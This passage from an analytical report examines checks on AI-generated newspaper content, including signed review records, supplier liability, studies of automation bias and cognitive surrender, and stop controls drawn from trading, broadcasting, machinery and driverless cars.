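A full check would take far longer. The guide advertised 303 things to do, taste and try. At an assumed five minutes each, checking them all would take about 25 hours, or 50 hours if two newspapers checked the same text separately. The real figure would be lower because some entries, such as advice to fly a kite on a breezy afternoon, don't need checking. But Defector points out that a good part of any newspaper comes from elsewhere, including wire reports, comics, crosswords and Sunday magazines. A small paper can't recheck all of this, and it buys much of it because it can't afford to produce its own.

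The duty could be lighter for material that carries the supplier's name and stricter for anything published under the newspaper's own name. A label would have shown readers whose work the list was, though it would not have corrected it. EU law would not have required even a label from a newspaper that only reprinted someone else's AI text.

### A signed record of review

The newspapers wrongly believed that King had checked the guide. A record attached to the text could have corrected that belief. It might show who had checked the piece, which facts they had checked and against what sources, and whether anyone had changed the text since. The writer would make the first entry, and each company would add its own before passing the text on.

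For the reading list, an editor at King would have had to write something like "looked up all 15 titles in a library catalogue", leave the entry blank or lie. Staff in the circulation department would not have needed editorial training to see from a blank entry that nobody had signed, and they could then have sent the pages to an editor or refused to pay for them.

Filling in the record would take little time, perhaps a few minutes per article, but the checking it describes would take longer. Syndicators and newspapers would also need a shared format that their publishing systems would preserve. The record would have to leave out confidential sources.

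The main objection is that a signature does not prove a careful review. In 2026 the *Sacramento Bee* used McClatchy's repackaging tool on its reporting of sexual assault allegations against Eric Swalwell, then a member of Congress. Reporters who had worked on the original reviewed the new version, as company policy required, but missed a sentence that mixed up the experiences of different women, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. They could have signed a record in good faith. A publication can also put someone's name on work they had no part in. Press Gazette, a British trade publication, reports that in September 2026 Cleveland.com credited a story to a reporter who was on her honeymoon and had not worked on it.

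A record could even make buyers less careful, if they treated a signature as a reason not to check. The list spread in much the same way, with buyers relying on King's reputation instead of checking. The risk is smaller if the record names specific facts, because a buyer can then test two or three of them.

Records should be required for every syndicated article, not only those declared to be AI-made, because writers may not disclose that they used AI. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, ran a detector on 186,000 articles from the websites of 1,500 American newspapers. It classified about 9% of them as partly or wholly AI-generated, though that figure is an estimate because detectors make mistakes. Few of the articles disclosed any use of AI, and Buscaglia didn't disclose his either.

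### Liability for the supplier

Kennedy argues that King should have edited the guide thoroughly before sending it out, even if the newspapers were entitled not to edit it themselves. The economic case for this is strong, because one check at King would have protected every client. On the assumption used above, that check would have taken 25 hours no matter how many newspapers bought the guide. Making the supplier pay for errors would give it a reason to spend that time.

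The newspapers could arrange this by contract, without a new law. King could promise that it had verified the facts, and agree to refund the price if it had not and to cover its clients' losses. If King promised only to prohibit AI, it could reply that its freelancer had deceived it, but it would not have that excuse if it had promised that an editor would check every name, title and quotation.

Suppliers would raise prices to cover the cost, and some might stop selling cheap supplements. Hearst, which had revenue of $13 billion in 2024, could absorb a claim that would ruin a small syndicator. A supplier might also try to recover the money from its freelancers, who could rarely pay and may have had the least time to check.

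Damages are also a problem. The Sun-Times could calculate the revenue it gave up by not charging for the section, but it could not easily put a figure on the trust it lost. A reader who spent ten minutes searching for *Nightshade Market* has no loss worth suing over. For errors this small, the threat of a lawsuit would probably not have changed how King worked, though losing clients might have.

Liability would be more practical if it applied to false records. A newspaper would only have to show that King had signed for a check that nobody had made, without proving how good King's editing was or what a lost reader was worth. The contract could set a fixed payment for a false record in advance. The newspaper would still have to look up a few titles itself, or it might never discover that a record was false.

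## Experiments on whether people catch AI errors

A signed record can show that someone checked a text, but not whether that person would have noticed a mistake. Psychologists were studying this problem long before generative AI, mostly under the name "automation bias", which means relying too readily on a machine.

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. An editor makes an error of commission when she acts on wrong output, such as by approving an AI summary with the wrong date. She makes an error of omission when she overlooks a problem because she relied on a tool to warn her, such as a misspelled name in an article that a checking tool passed. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying difficulty in 1983. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) summarises her argument that automation leaves people with the hardest part of the job, watching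 for the unexpected, while eroding their skill at it.

A machine's answer can influence people who are free to ignore it. In a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen, participants made decisions about pretrial cases, some with a computer-generated risk score. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the score did not make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened racial disparities. Chatbots also give fluent reasons for their answers, which may make their mistakes even harder to doubt.

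### Cognitive surrender

In the working paper *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Wharton business school researchers Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer as one's own with little scrutiny. They consider it broader than automation bias because the person stops reasoning about the question altogether. The paper reports three experiments with 1,372 participants.

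Participants answered seven short puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

Most participants could consult a chatbot beside each puzzle. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, always with a short explanation. In the first experiment, with 359 people, participants consulted it on just over half the puzzles. When it gave them a wrong answer, they followed it about 80% of the time.

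That figure overstates the harm the chatbot did, since many people would have made the same mistake without it. Participants without a chatbot solved 46% of the puzzles. Those with one solved 71% when it was set to be right and 32% when it was set to be wrong, so the faulty chatbot lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points compared with having no chatbot. The effect was presumably larger on people who consulted it, because the average includes puzzles on which participants never opened it.

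Access to the chatbot also raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, although about half its answers were wrong. Participants who saw more wrong answers were not significantly less confident. This is a bad sign for any review system that relies on editors to ask for help when they feel unsure.

In the second experiment, some participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. Their accuracy with the chatbot available fell from 52% to 39%, but they showed no reliable increase in following wrong advice. When they rejected a wrong answer, they still got the puzzle wrong more often than right, perhaps partly because the researchers counted running out of time as a mistake.

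In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the control group. The experiment can't show whether the money or the feedback made the difference. Editors would find such feedback harder to get, because they may never hear about an error they let through.

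### Why people stop saying "I don't know"

An editor who can't confirm a claim should hold the story or cut the sentence. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) studied a similar choice in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, which reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants could answer or decline to answer questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. The researchers chose questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong.

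In one experiment, participants without AI declined to answer 44% of the time, compared with 3% for those who could ask for AI advice. In another, access to AI raised average confidence from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale, while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%.

The last experiment is the most relevant to editing because the advice appeared whether or not participants wanted it, like an AI draft in an editor's queue. With AI, participants declined to answer only 1% of the time, compared with 35% without it. When they could win or lose 10 cents on each answer, participants with AI declined 7% of the time. Ten cents is a small stake compared with a journalist's reputation, so professional pressure might have a larger effect.

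### Journalists and fact-checkers

*The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools* (Wang, Lua and colleagues, 2025) is the study closest to a real newsroom, but also one of the smallest. Five student journalists used an AI tool for 14 weeks to turn news articles into scripts for short videos, with a researcher acting as their editor.

The students made 26 videos. The editor found 15 major faults, serious enough to require a complete reshoot, and 19 minor ones. She attributed 11 of the major faults and 15 of the minor ones to the AI. The students had to speak the lines on camera, so they had done more than skim the scripts.

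Two professional television journalists did little better at first. The AI had introduced four of the six major faults in their videos. One journalist filmed a line about "training my own railings" and told the editor afterwards, "The AI said it; I thought it was a thing." Both improved quickly with coaching, and their third videos needed no changes.

The study is good evidence that trained journalists can overlook strange AI text and that a second person can help. It is weaker evidence about factual errors, because many of the faults concerned tone or length, and the most common major fault was a script that sounded too positive. The researchers counted only the errors the editor found, so the number she missed is unknown.

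Fact-checking is also difficult because experts often disagree about what counts as an error. *NewsBench* (2026), a test of AI news reporting, had experts verify individual claims. Their agreement scored 0.39, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Fact-checkers then reviewed more than 200 claims that experts had marked true but an AI judge had flagged as false. In 60% of these cases, the AI was right or the claim was ambiguous. One such claim was that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained, an error an editor could easily miss because it depends on the word "all".

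People can trust AI too little as well as too much. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), a study of people checking data-driven articles, one participant stopped using an AI checker for the rest of the session after a single wrong verdict. The tool was right about 44 of 45 true claims, so that participant may have missed some useful help. More than half of the 22 participants let the AI check first and then decided for themselves.

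### Telling AI images and text from human work

Experiments on AI images appear to contradict each other. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, reported that 165 people were right 54% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, reported that 1,664 people were right 85% of the time on average.

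The choice of pictures probably explains much of the gap. Pavão deliberately chose difficult cases made with Midjourney, while Kim and Kim used portraits from ChatGPT and Google's Imagen 3. In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025), people recognised 76% of AI images overall, but the figure for individual images ranged from 32% to 99%. An average is therefore a poor guide to whether a picture editor will recognise a particular AI image.

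Conditions and experience matter too. In Kim and Kim's experiment, people on computers scored almost four points higher than people on phones, though the two groups may have differed in other ways. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) reports that, by majority vote, five people who often used AI for writing correctly identified the authorship of all 60 articles in a test. Four people with little such experience did about as well as chance. Newsrooms may therefore get better results by choosing reviewers who are familiar with AI text.

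Software could take over some of this work. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports that the newest image-reading models spot AI portraits better than young adults do, although the models' confidence is a poorer guide to whether they are right. But recognising AI material is a different task from catching errors in it. A genuine photograph can have a false caption, and an editor who knows that AI wrote a summary still has to check its facts.

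### How closely the experiments resemble editing

Most of these experiments differ from editing in ways that make people look worse at catching errors. Shaw and Nave's participants solved puzzles, and Marcoccia and colleagues' participants couldn't watch the films again. Editors usually have the source article, know the subject and can call the reporter. They also have a professional reason to look for mistakes.

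Other differences from newsroom work make the experiments overstate how well people catch errors. Participants worked through a handful of questions, while an editor may face dozens of summaries at the end of a shift. About half of the chatbot's answers in Shaw and Nave's experiments were wrong. A newsroom tool would be right far more often, so its users would have less reason to check carefully. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) also notes that controlled studies of oversight mostly use artificial checking tasks.

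Evidence from published newspapers avoids the artificial setting of an experiment but can't isolate the effect of review. Russell and colleagues ran a detector on American newspaper articles and also found that those it flagged as AI-generated were 8.2 times as likely to contain invented claims as those it classified as human-written. Editors may have read the flagged articles and missed the errors, or nobody may have read them, as happened with the summer reading list.

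The exact rates from the laboratory therefore shouldn't be applied to newsrooms. The general pattern is more likely to apply there, because people accepted fluent mistakes in puzzles, film questions and journalists' video scripts. Access to AI also made people more confident in the puzzle and film experiments, but the newsroom study did not measure confidence.

### Fatigue in newsrooms

The Reuters Institute's 2026 interviews suggest that review is tiring as well as difficult. Sannuta Raghu, head of AI product at Scroll, said staff now had to go over text with a "fine-tooth comb" when they would once have been comfortable publishing it. Scroll limits how much staff review because of the resulting fatigue.

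Annika Ruoranen, formerly responsible for AI policy at the Finnish broadcaster YLE, said middle managers were already "super packed" with daily work before she asked them to oversee AI too. Ibrahim Shehu, editor-in-chief of Nigeria's Media Trust Group, worried that many young people in his newsroom had stopped thinking much for themselves.

These accounts help identify a problem but don't measure it. The interviewees were leaders, experts and academics, so most were describing other people's fatigue. The published interviews don't specify the size of Scroll's limit or show whether staff caught more errors after it began. But they describe fatigue that short experiments can hardly detect.

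### Illustration: a day's review

Suppose a news service produces 1,000 AI-written items a day, 5% of them contain a serious error, and editors catch 70% of those errors. These figures are assumptions.

- Items with a serious error: 1,000 × 5% = 50
- Errors caught: 50 × 70% = 35
- Errors published: 50 − 35 = 15
- Time at four minutes an item: 1,000 × 4 = 4,000 minutes, or about 67 hours

The service would need about ten editors if each could review for seven hours a day, or 17 if they could concentrate for only four.

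An error rate of 5% may be somewhat high, but it isn't absurd. In an October 2026 test of document summaries, the newest models from four leading companies had hallucination rates of 6.5% to 19.2% (*GauntletScore*, 2026). The test defines a hallucination as any claim that the source doesn't support, and many such claims would be too minor to count as serious errors.

The calculation also leaves out mistakes that editors introduce. If they wrongly changed 1% of the 950 correct items, they would add nearly ten errors to the 15 they missed.

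A more accurate tool might be worth having even if it makes reviewers less alert. If 1% of 1,000 items contained a serious error and editors caught 30% of those errors, seven would reach readers instead of 15.

### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green (2021), a public policy scholar at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of algorithms used by governments. He argues that people are generally unable to do the oversight these policies ask of them, so the policies make faulty algorithms seem acceptable without fixing them. Vendors and agencies can then avoid responsibility by pointing to the human overseer.

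Green wrote about governments, but the argument applies easily to a newsroom. A publisher might reject a tool that makes 50 serious errors a day, then accept it because editors will review everything. In this illustration, each of ten editors would miss one or two errors a day without being unusually careless. The publisher could blame them, although it chose the tool and set the workload.

The EU's labelling exemption for reviewed text is open to the same criticism. If a conscientious editor misses an error, readers get an incorrect article without a label. Green's more recent comments on Google's oversight of Gmail accounts are about workload. The reviewers have many cases and tight schedules, according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025).

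Green proposes replacing this trust in individual overseers with institutional oversight. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its human oversight works. The public would then review that justification, and the agency would need democratic approval to adopt the algorithm. The first stage would suit a newsroom, where an editor-in-chief could demand test results before launching a tool. But the second would threaten press freedom by giving the public or its representatives a veto over a newspaper's editorial tools.

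### Designing a review that works

Defenders of human review can reply that these failures come from poor design. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework by researchers from several disciplines, defines oversight as a deliberate activity meant to reduce risk sufficiently in a specific task. An editor who glances at a queue between meetings does not meet that definition.

The news service could improve its review by checking fewer items more carefully. In the table below, it checks 400 of its 1,000 items. The last two rows assume it can pick out a group of risky items, such as those about crime, health and elections, that contains 40 of the 50 errors.

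| Arrangement | Share of errors caught among items checked | Hours | Errors published |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 items, 4 minutes each | 70% | 67 | 15 |
| Random 400, 4 minutes each | 70% | 27 | 36 |
| Riskiest 400, 4 minutes each | 70% | 27 | 22 |
| Riskiest 400, 8 minutes each | 90% | 53 | 14 |

The last arrangement does slightly better than checking everything and takes less time, but only if the service can predict where the errors are and extra review time helps. A random sample is a poor way to stop individual errors, though the best way to estimate how many there are. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems with almost equal accuracy. To reach a set level of reliability, one needed people to review 39% of its work and the other 30%. Some systems are presumably better than others at indicating which outputs need checking.

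A service could test whether its editors are paying attention by slipping items with known mistakes into the review queue and counting how many they catch. It would automatically block any they miss from publication. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) recommends planting an error as part of a fixed procedure that begins with establishing the right answer independently. An editor following it would read the source article before the AI summary.

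A few seeded errors are not enough to measure a catch rate precisely. If editors caught 14 out of 20, their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 48% to 85%, so the service would have to combine several weeks of results.

Seeding errors might also keep reviewers alert, but perhaps not for long. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people supervising AI agents, participants who had just seen an obvious failure fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects in the next task. When a task with correct output came in between, they fixed one of 11. The numbers are small, but they suggest that seeding one error a month would do little to keep reviewers alert.

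A countdown for each item would probably repeat the harm in Shaw and Nave's second experiment. A daily limit on how many items one person reviews, like Scroll's, makes more sense, although none of these experiments tested one. Faster reviewing also isn't necessarily better. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, designed a clearer display of an AI agent's work. It helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

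A precise list of checks may help more than a general instruction to review. According to *GauntletScore*, in September 2026 the Tenth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, proposed that a person verify the cited authorities, quotations and citations in any filing prepared with generative AI. A newsroom could similarly require an editor to compare every name, date, number and quotation with the source. The editor might still miss a misleading emphasis, but would find it harder to approve a text just because it is well written.

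Kasper Lindskow, head of AI at the Danish publisher JP/Politikens, told the Reuters Institute that checks across many outputs would become more necessary as AI became more central to newsrooms. Factchequeado, which serves Spanish-speaking audiences in the United States, evaluates its chatbot every two weeks and has negotiated regular automated tests with its supplier. Such checks can show that a tool often reports proposals as decisions, but by then readers may already have read that a library has closed when its closure was only proposed. The checks therefore work best alongside review of the riskiest items before publication.

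These measures address only part of Green's argument. Even with money and immediate feedback, Shaw and Nave's participants followed 58% of the wrong answers they received. But seeded errors and random samples would give a newsroom the evidence that Green wants institutions to produce before they rely on human oversight. If the newsroom found that editors were missing half of the serious errors, it could restrict the tool to simpler items or switch it off.

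## How trading, broadcasting, machinery and driverless cars are stopped and supervised

Before a newsroom can switch off a faulty AI tool, staff need to know who may do it, on what evidence, and what happens to work in progress. Stock markets, live broadcasters, factories and driverless car companies have long dealt with these questions. Their stop controls work best when a machine can measure the danger and everything passes through one point. Generative media often meets neither condition, but some of these industries' methods are still worth copying.

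### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes because its staff did not stop a faulty program. The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement with the SEC, the US stock market regulator, in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

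Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones. A function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003, was still on the servers. Power Peg had a counter that stopped it once it had filled the customer's order, but in 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest the function.

In July 2012 Knight wrote new code to replace Power Peg, reusing the marker that had once activated it. A technician copied the code to only seven of the eight servers, and Knight had no rule requiring a colleague to check the work. On the eighth server the marker still started Power Peg, which no longer received a signal to stop.

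The timeline below combines the SEC's findings with an analysis of New York Stock Exchange trading volumes in *Trading Program Ran Amok, With No ‘Off’ Switch* (Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced, 2012). The time of the phone call comes from a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Knight Trading Losses Attributed To Old, Dormant Software* (2012).

| New York time | Event |
|---|---|
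| From 8:01 | Knight's system sends staff 97 emails mentioning a "Power Peg disabled" error, and nobody acts on them |
| 9:30 | The market opens and the eighth server starts sending orders without limit |
| First minute | Trading in all the exchange's stocks is 12% above its recent average |
| Third minute | Trading is 116% above average |
| About 9:35 | Exchange officials phone Knight about unusual price swings |
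| 9:58 | The excess trading peaks, at about six times the usual volume |
| About 10:15 | Volume is nearly back to normal |

Senior staff at Knight saw a huge position building up in one account soon after the market opened. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could block orders. The monitoring screen didn't display the limits or send alerts, so the person watching had to remember them.

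Knight's engineers tried to repair the software while it was still trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too. By the end, the router had made 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

Knight lost an average of roughly $10 million a minute. If it had disconnected the router when the exchange first called, it might have lost about $50 million at that rate, and probably less, because trading was still building up. It is unclear who ended the episode. The SEC says Knight stopped the orders, but according to a report quoted on Slashdot, the exchange called several times before deciding to shut the firm off.

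Traders told Silver-Greenberg and colleagues that firms like Knight usually have a command that stops trading immediately. Knight had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one trading group, but not for this router. The SEC concluded that Knight's technology staff had also needed "clear guidance" on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Without that guidance, they looked for the cause while the router was running, though they could have done so just as well with it off.

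### What the trading rules require

Knight was already subject to a rule meant to prevent this. The US market access rule (Code of Federal Regulations, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5*, 2011) requires brokers to set credit and capital limits in advance and to reject orders that would exceed them, orders with an implausible price or size, and apparent duplicates. The financial limits must be under the broker's direct and exclusive control. The broker must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them.

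In March 2012, Knight's chief executive signed a certificate stating only that the firm had "processes" to comply with the rule, and he didn't notice the mistake. Knight later paid $12 million in the first case under the rule (SEC, 2013). The penalty was small compared with the trading loss, but the regulator could bring the case over missing controls without showing that anyone had intended harm.

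European rules specify in more detail how trading must be stopped. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which Britain kept after leaving the EU, requires firms that trade by algorithm to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders. Firms must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client behind each order. Their monitoring systems must raise an alert within five seconds of a relevant event. If a strategy repeats more than a set number of times, the trading system must disable itself until a designated employee turns it back on.

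The firm must also be able to shut an algorithm down without causing disorder in the market, and must test these arrangements every year. The kill function does not undo completed trades. It would have cancelled Knight's unfilled orders, but Knight would have kept the shares it had already bought.

ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), an answer from the EU's financial markets regulator, explains that a trading firm may meet the legal requirement for a kill function with a mixture of switches and procedures, as long as a single decision can withdraw all its orders. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires trading venues to have their own kill function. They must be able to cancel a firm's orders if, for example, the firm asks them to because it is technically unable to do so itself.

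In February 2026 ESMA published its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, non-binding guidance for national regulators. ESMA expects firms to check the total of the small orders against the original order, to catch a loop like Knight's. A firm that uses another company's algorithm remains responsible for it and should be able to suspend it without that company's consent. ESMA also recommends that firms consider retesting an algorithm after changing the logic of its kill switch.

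### Citigroup's 711 warnings

Trading firms also use human approval, which can fail, as it did at Citigroup in London. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the FCA, Britain's financial conduct regulator, describes a trader who meant to sell $58 million of shares on 2 May 2022 but typed the value into the quantity field, creating an order for $444 billion.

The system had hard blocks, which a trader could not override, and soft blocks, warnings that a trader could dismiss. It listed both in one pop-up window of 711 messages, with only the first 18 visible without scrolling. According to the Bank of England's *Final Notice*, 65 were hard blocks. The trader dismissed all the soft ones. A second window gave the remaining total, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

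By then, hard blocks had stopped $248 billion of the order. Further controls blocked or suspended most of the rest, so Citigroup sold only $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order. The trader cancelled it 14 minutes after placing it. European share prices fell sharply for a few minutes, and the firm lost $48 million. The desk responsible for watching trades did not escalate 284 alerts about the order. Another team emailed that desk about the order 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled it.

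The automatic limits stopped most of the order, but they had gaps. Citigroup's New York desk had applied a hard limit to the total value of an order since 2013, while the London desk had none. The FCA fined the firm £27.8 million and criticised both the missing limit and the pop-up's design. An editor approving an AI draft covered in dozens of equally prominent warnings could easily dismiss them without reading them all, as the trader did.

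### Halting a whole market

American exchanges also halt trading for everyone when prices fall far enough. *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, a US government guide for investors, lists three levels of decline, measured from the previous day's close of the S&P 500 share index. The index points below assume a close of 6,000.

| Fall in one day | Index level | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 5,580 | 15-minute halt, if before 3:25 p.m. |
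| 13% | 5,220 | 15-minute halt, if before 3:25 p.m. |
| 20% | 4,800 | Trading ends for the day |

If a single stock's price reaches the edge of its own permitted band and stays there for 15 seconds, trading in that stock pauses for five minutes.

Morris (2020) reported in *Wall Street circuit breakers* that on 9 March 2020, as the coronavirus spread, the market fell 7% and trading halted less than five minutes after opening. The halt depends only on the size of the fall, so nobody had to decide whether investors were right to sell. This makes the halt quick and hard to argue with, and the pause gives people a chance to think.

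### The broadcaster's delay and dump button

Radio and television stations use a short delay to catch swearing, nudity or violence during live programmes. A delay unit stores the studio's output for several seconds before sending it to the transmitter.

Suppose a radio station broadcasts with a ten-second delay and a caller swears at 10:00:00. Listeners would hear it at 10:00:10. At 10:00:04 the producer presses the dump button, and the delay unit discards the ten seconds of audio it is holding. Listeners lose the swear word, six seconds of harmless conversation before it and four seconds after it, then hear the programme live. The station has no protection until the unit rebuilds the delay, usually by stretching the pauses in speech slightly. Some units discard only part of the audio they hold so that some delay remains.

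On radio, the person at the button is usually a producer or the mixing desk operator. On television, control room staff can also mute the sound or cut to another camera. The person at the button has a few seconds to decide, and the audience never sees or approves the decision.

No general US rule requires broadcasters to delay live broadcasts, but they have good reason to do so. Federal law bans indecent material on broadcast radio and television between 6 a.m. and 10 p.m. Congress raised the maximum fine tenfold in 2006, to $325,000 per violation, after Janet Jackson's breast was briefly visible during the 2004 Super Bowl. Stations also need the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to renew their licences. But the standard is open to dispute. In 2012 the Supreme Court set aside the FCC's findings against Fox and ABC because it had not given the companies fair notice of what it prohibited.

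A delay also depends on someone pressing the button in time. On 28 September 2012 Fox News showed helicopter footage of a car chase in Arizona with a five-second delay. When the driver got out and began behaving erratically, the presenter, Shepard Smith, shouted at the control room to cut away. The network kept showing the footage, and viewers saw the man shoot himself. Fox apologised and blamed "severe human error". BuzzFeed then posted the clip on YouTube, where Fox's dump button had no effect.

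Fox News had added the delay voluntarily. The federal indecency rules did not apply to it because it is a cable channel, and they do not cover violence anyway. The delay gave staff enough time to cut away in principle, but they needed a clear order to do so at the first sign of danger, much as Knight's engineers needed a clear order to disconnect.

### Why an emergency stop may need power

Factory machines have the most familiar stop control, a red button on a yellow background. The international standard for emergency stops, ISO 13850, requires the stop to override the machine's other functions. The button stays engaged until someone resets it, and resetting it must not restart the machine. EU law requires emergency stops on most machinery, except where one would not reduce the risk.

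A related standard for electrical equipment, IEC 60204-1, defines three categories of stop:

- Category 0 cuts the power to the moving parts immediately.
- Category 1 uses power to bring the machine to a controlled stop, then cuts it.
- Category 2 brings the machine to a controlled stop and leaves the power on.

An emergency stop has to be category 0 or category 1, and the designer chooses between them after assessing the risks. Cutting the power can make things worse. A crane that lifts steel with an electromagnet would drop its load, and a robot arm without a brake could fall on someone.

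Heavy parts also keep moving after the power is cut. If the cylinders of a hypothetical newspaper press turn ten times a second and slow steadily to a stop over 60 seconds, they make another 300 turns. If the motors brake them steadily over five seconds, they make 25, which is much safer for a worker whose sleeve is caught in the press.

Engineers treat the emergency stop button as a secondary protection. ISO 13850 makes it an addition to guards and other safeguards, which should keep people away from the danger. Manufacturers and employers should also test the button when they install the machine and at intervals afterwards. A newsroom that relied on an off switch and published everything unchecked would resemble a factory that ran a machine with a stop button but no guards.

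### Driverless cars and the Cruise suspension

When a driverless car can't continue safely, it has to reach what engineers call a minimal risk condition, usually by stopping somewhere out of traffic. It can't simply cut its engine on a motorway. Remote staff can help. At Waymo, the largest American operator, a car can send them a question about a confusing situation, such as a blocked lane, and use their answer, but the car keeps control of the driving.

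On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, so the car began to pull over, which would normally be safer than blocking the lane. The woman was under the car, and it dragged her about 20 feet.

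California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars on 24 October, 22 days after the crash. It found that the cars posed an unreasonable risk to the public and that Cruise had misrepresented their safety. The DMV said Cruise had not shown it the part of the video with the dragging at their first meeting. Cruise maintained that it had played the whole video. An outside law firm hired by Cruise later concluded that a poor internet connection might have kept officials from seeing all of it, but criticised the company for not pointing out what had happened.

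The suspension still allowed Cruise to test cars with a safety driver. Two days later the company stopped driverless operations nationwide, and in November it recalled 950 cars to change the software that controlled what they did after a crash. Although this was legally a recall, Cruise could install the fix on every car because it ran the whole fleet. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

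The DMV had used a milder measure before the crash. In August 2023, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet during the investigation, and the company agreed. This resembled throttling an AI system. It reduced the number of cars that could go wrong but did not correct their software.

California has since added faster controls under a law signed in 2024. Since 1 July 2026, police have been able to issue a notice to the company when one of its driverless cars breaks a traffic law. Companies must staff a phone line for the emergency services. If officials need an area clear, such as the street around a fire, the company has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid it. The DMV can still suspend a permit, and the federal road safety regulator can still demand a recall.

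Remote staff can fall behind when many driverless cars need help at once. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo cars stopped at dark traffic lights and blocked streets. Waymo said the cars were designed to handle such junctions but sometimes sent staff a request for confirmation, and a surge in these requests had created a backlog. A newsroom might face the same problem on election night, when its AI tools would produce more drafts than usual and editors would have less time to review them.

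### The four systems compared

| | Trading | Live broadcasting | Machinery | Driverless cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the control | The broker, with the exchange as a second holder | A producer or the control room | Any worker who can reach the button | The company; the regulator can suspend its permit |
| Measurable trigger | Price falls, order sizes and repeated trades | A few banned words; otherwise a person's judgement | An open guard can trigger a stop, but pressing the button takes judgement | Collisions and lost signals; a permit suspension takes judgement |
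| Safe state | Trading pauses and waiting orders are cancelled | The programme skips ahead or cuts away | Movement stops without dropping a load or trapping anyone | The car stops, usually out of traffic |
| Single point of control | The broker's connection and the exchange | The station's output before transmission | The machine's control system | The company's link to its fleet |
| Testing | Yearly in the EU; yearly review in the US | Left to US stations | At installation and at intervals | Mostly by the company, which certifies the results |

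Trading has the clearest triggers and the most detailed testing rules, but the Knight and Citigroup failures still happened. In both cases, the firm had left out a limit that would have worked. The better reason to copy trading's rules is that regulators could identify afterwards exactly which control was missing. In most of the media cases, such as the summer reading list, nobody had written down what the control should have been.

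### What newsrooms and AI companies could copy

The easiest feature to copy is an automatic limit. A tool that normally publishes 40 summaries an hour could shut itself off if it reached 80 in an hour, and stay off until a named editor turned it back on. This would catch a runaway program like Knight's but not a single false sentence about a library, because the number of summaries would be normal.

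A newsroom could get closer to a measurable trigger for accuracy by checking a random sample. Suppose an AI tool makes serious errors in 1% of its items, a rate the newsroom tolerates. Each day an editor checks 200 items, and the newsroom suspends the tool if six or more contain a serious error.

| True error rate | Errors expected in 200 items | Chance of a suspension that day |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | About 1.6% |
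| 5% | 10 | About 94% |

The newsroom would suspend a normally working tool about six times a year, and would usually stop a much worse one within a day. The calculation assumes that the editor catches every error in the sample, but the experiments on automation bias make this doubtful. At four minutes an item, checking the sample would take more than 13 hours, so a small newsroom would have to use a smaller sample and would detect problems later.

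The requirement to trace each trading order to an algorithm would also suit publishing. If a publisher recorded which tool and version produced each summary, it could find everything a faulty version had written and withdraw it all at once from its own site. ESMA's standard calls for a single decision but not a single button, so it suits a newsroom whose website, app and newsletter run on separate systems.

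ESMA expects a firm to be able to suspend a supplier's algorithm without the supplier's consent, and some companies already ask AI suppliers for the same right in their contracts. A publisher should also tell its staff when they may use that right. For example, the night editor may switch off the summary tool after one confirmed false report of a death, and look for the cause later. The editor should practise switching it off at least once a year.

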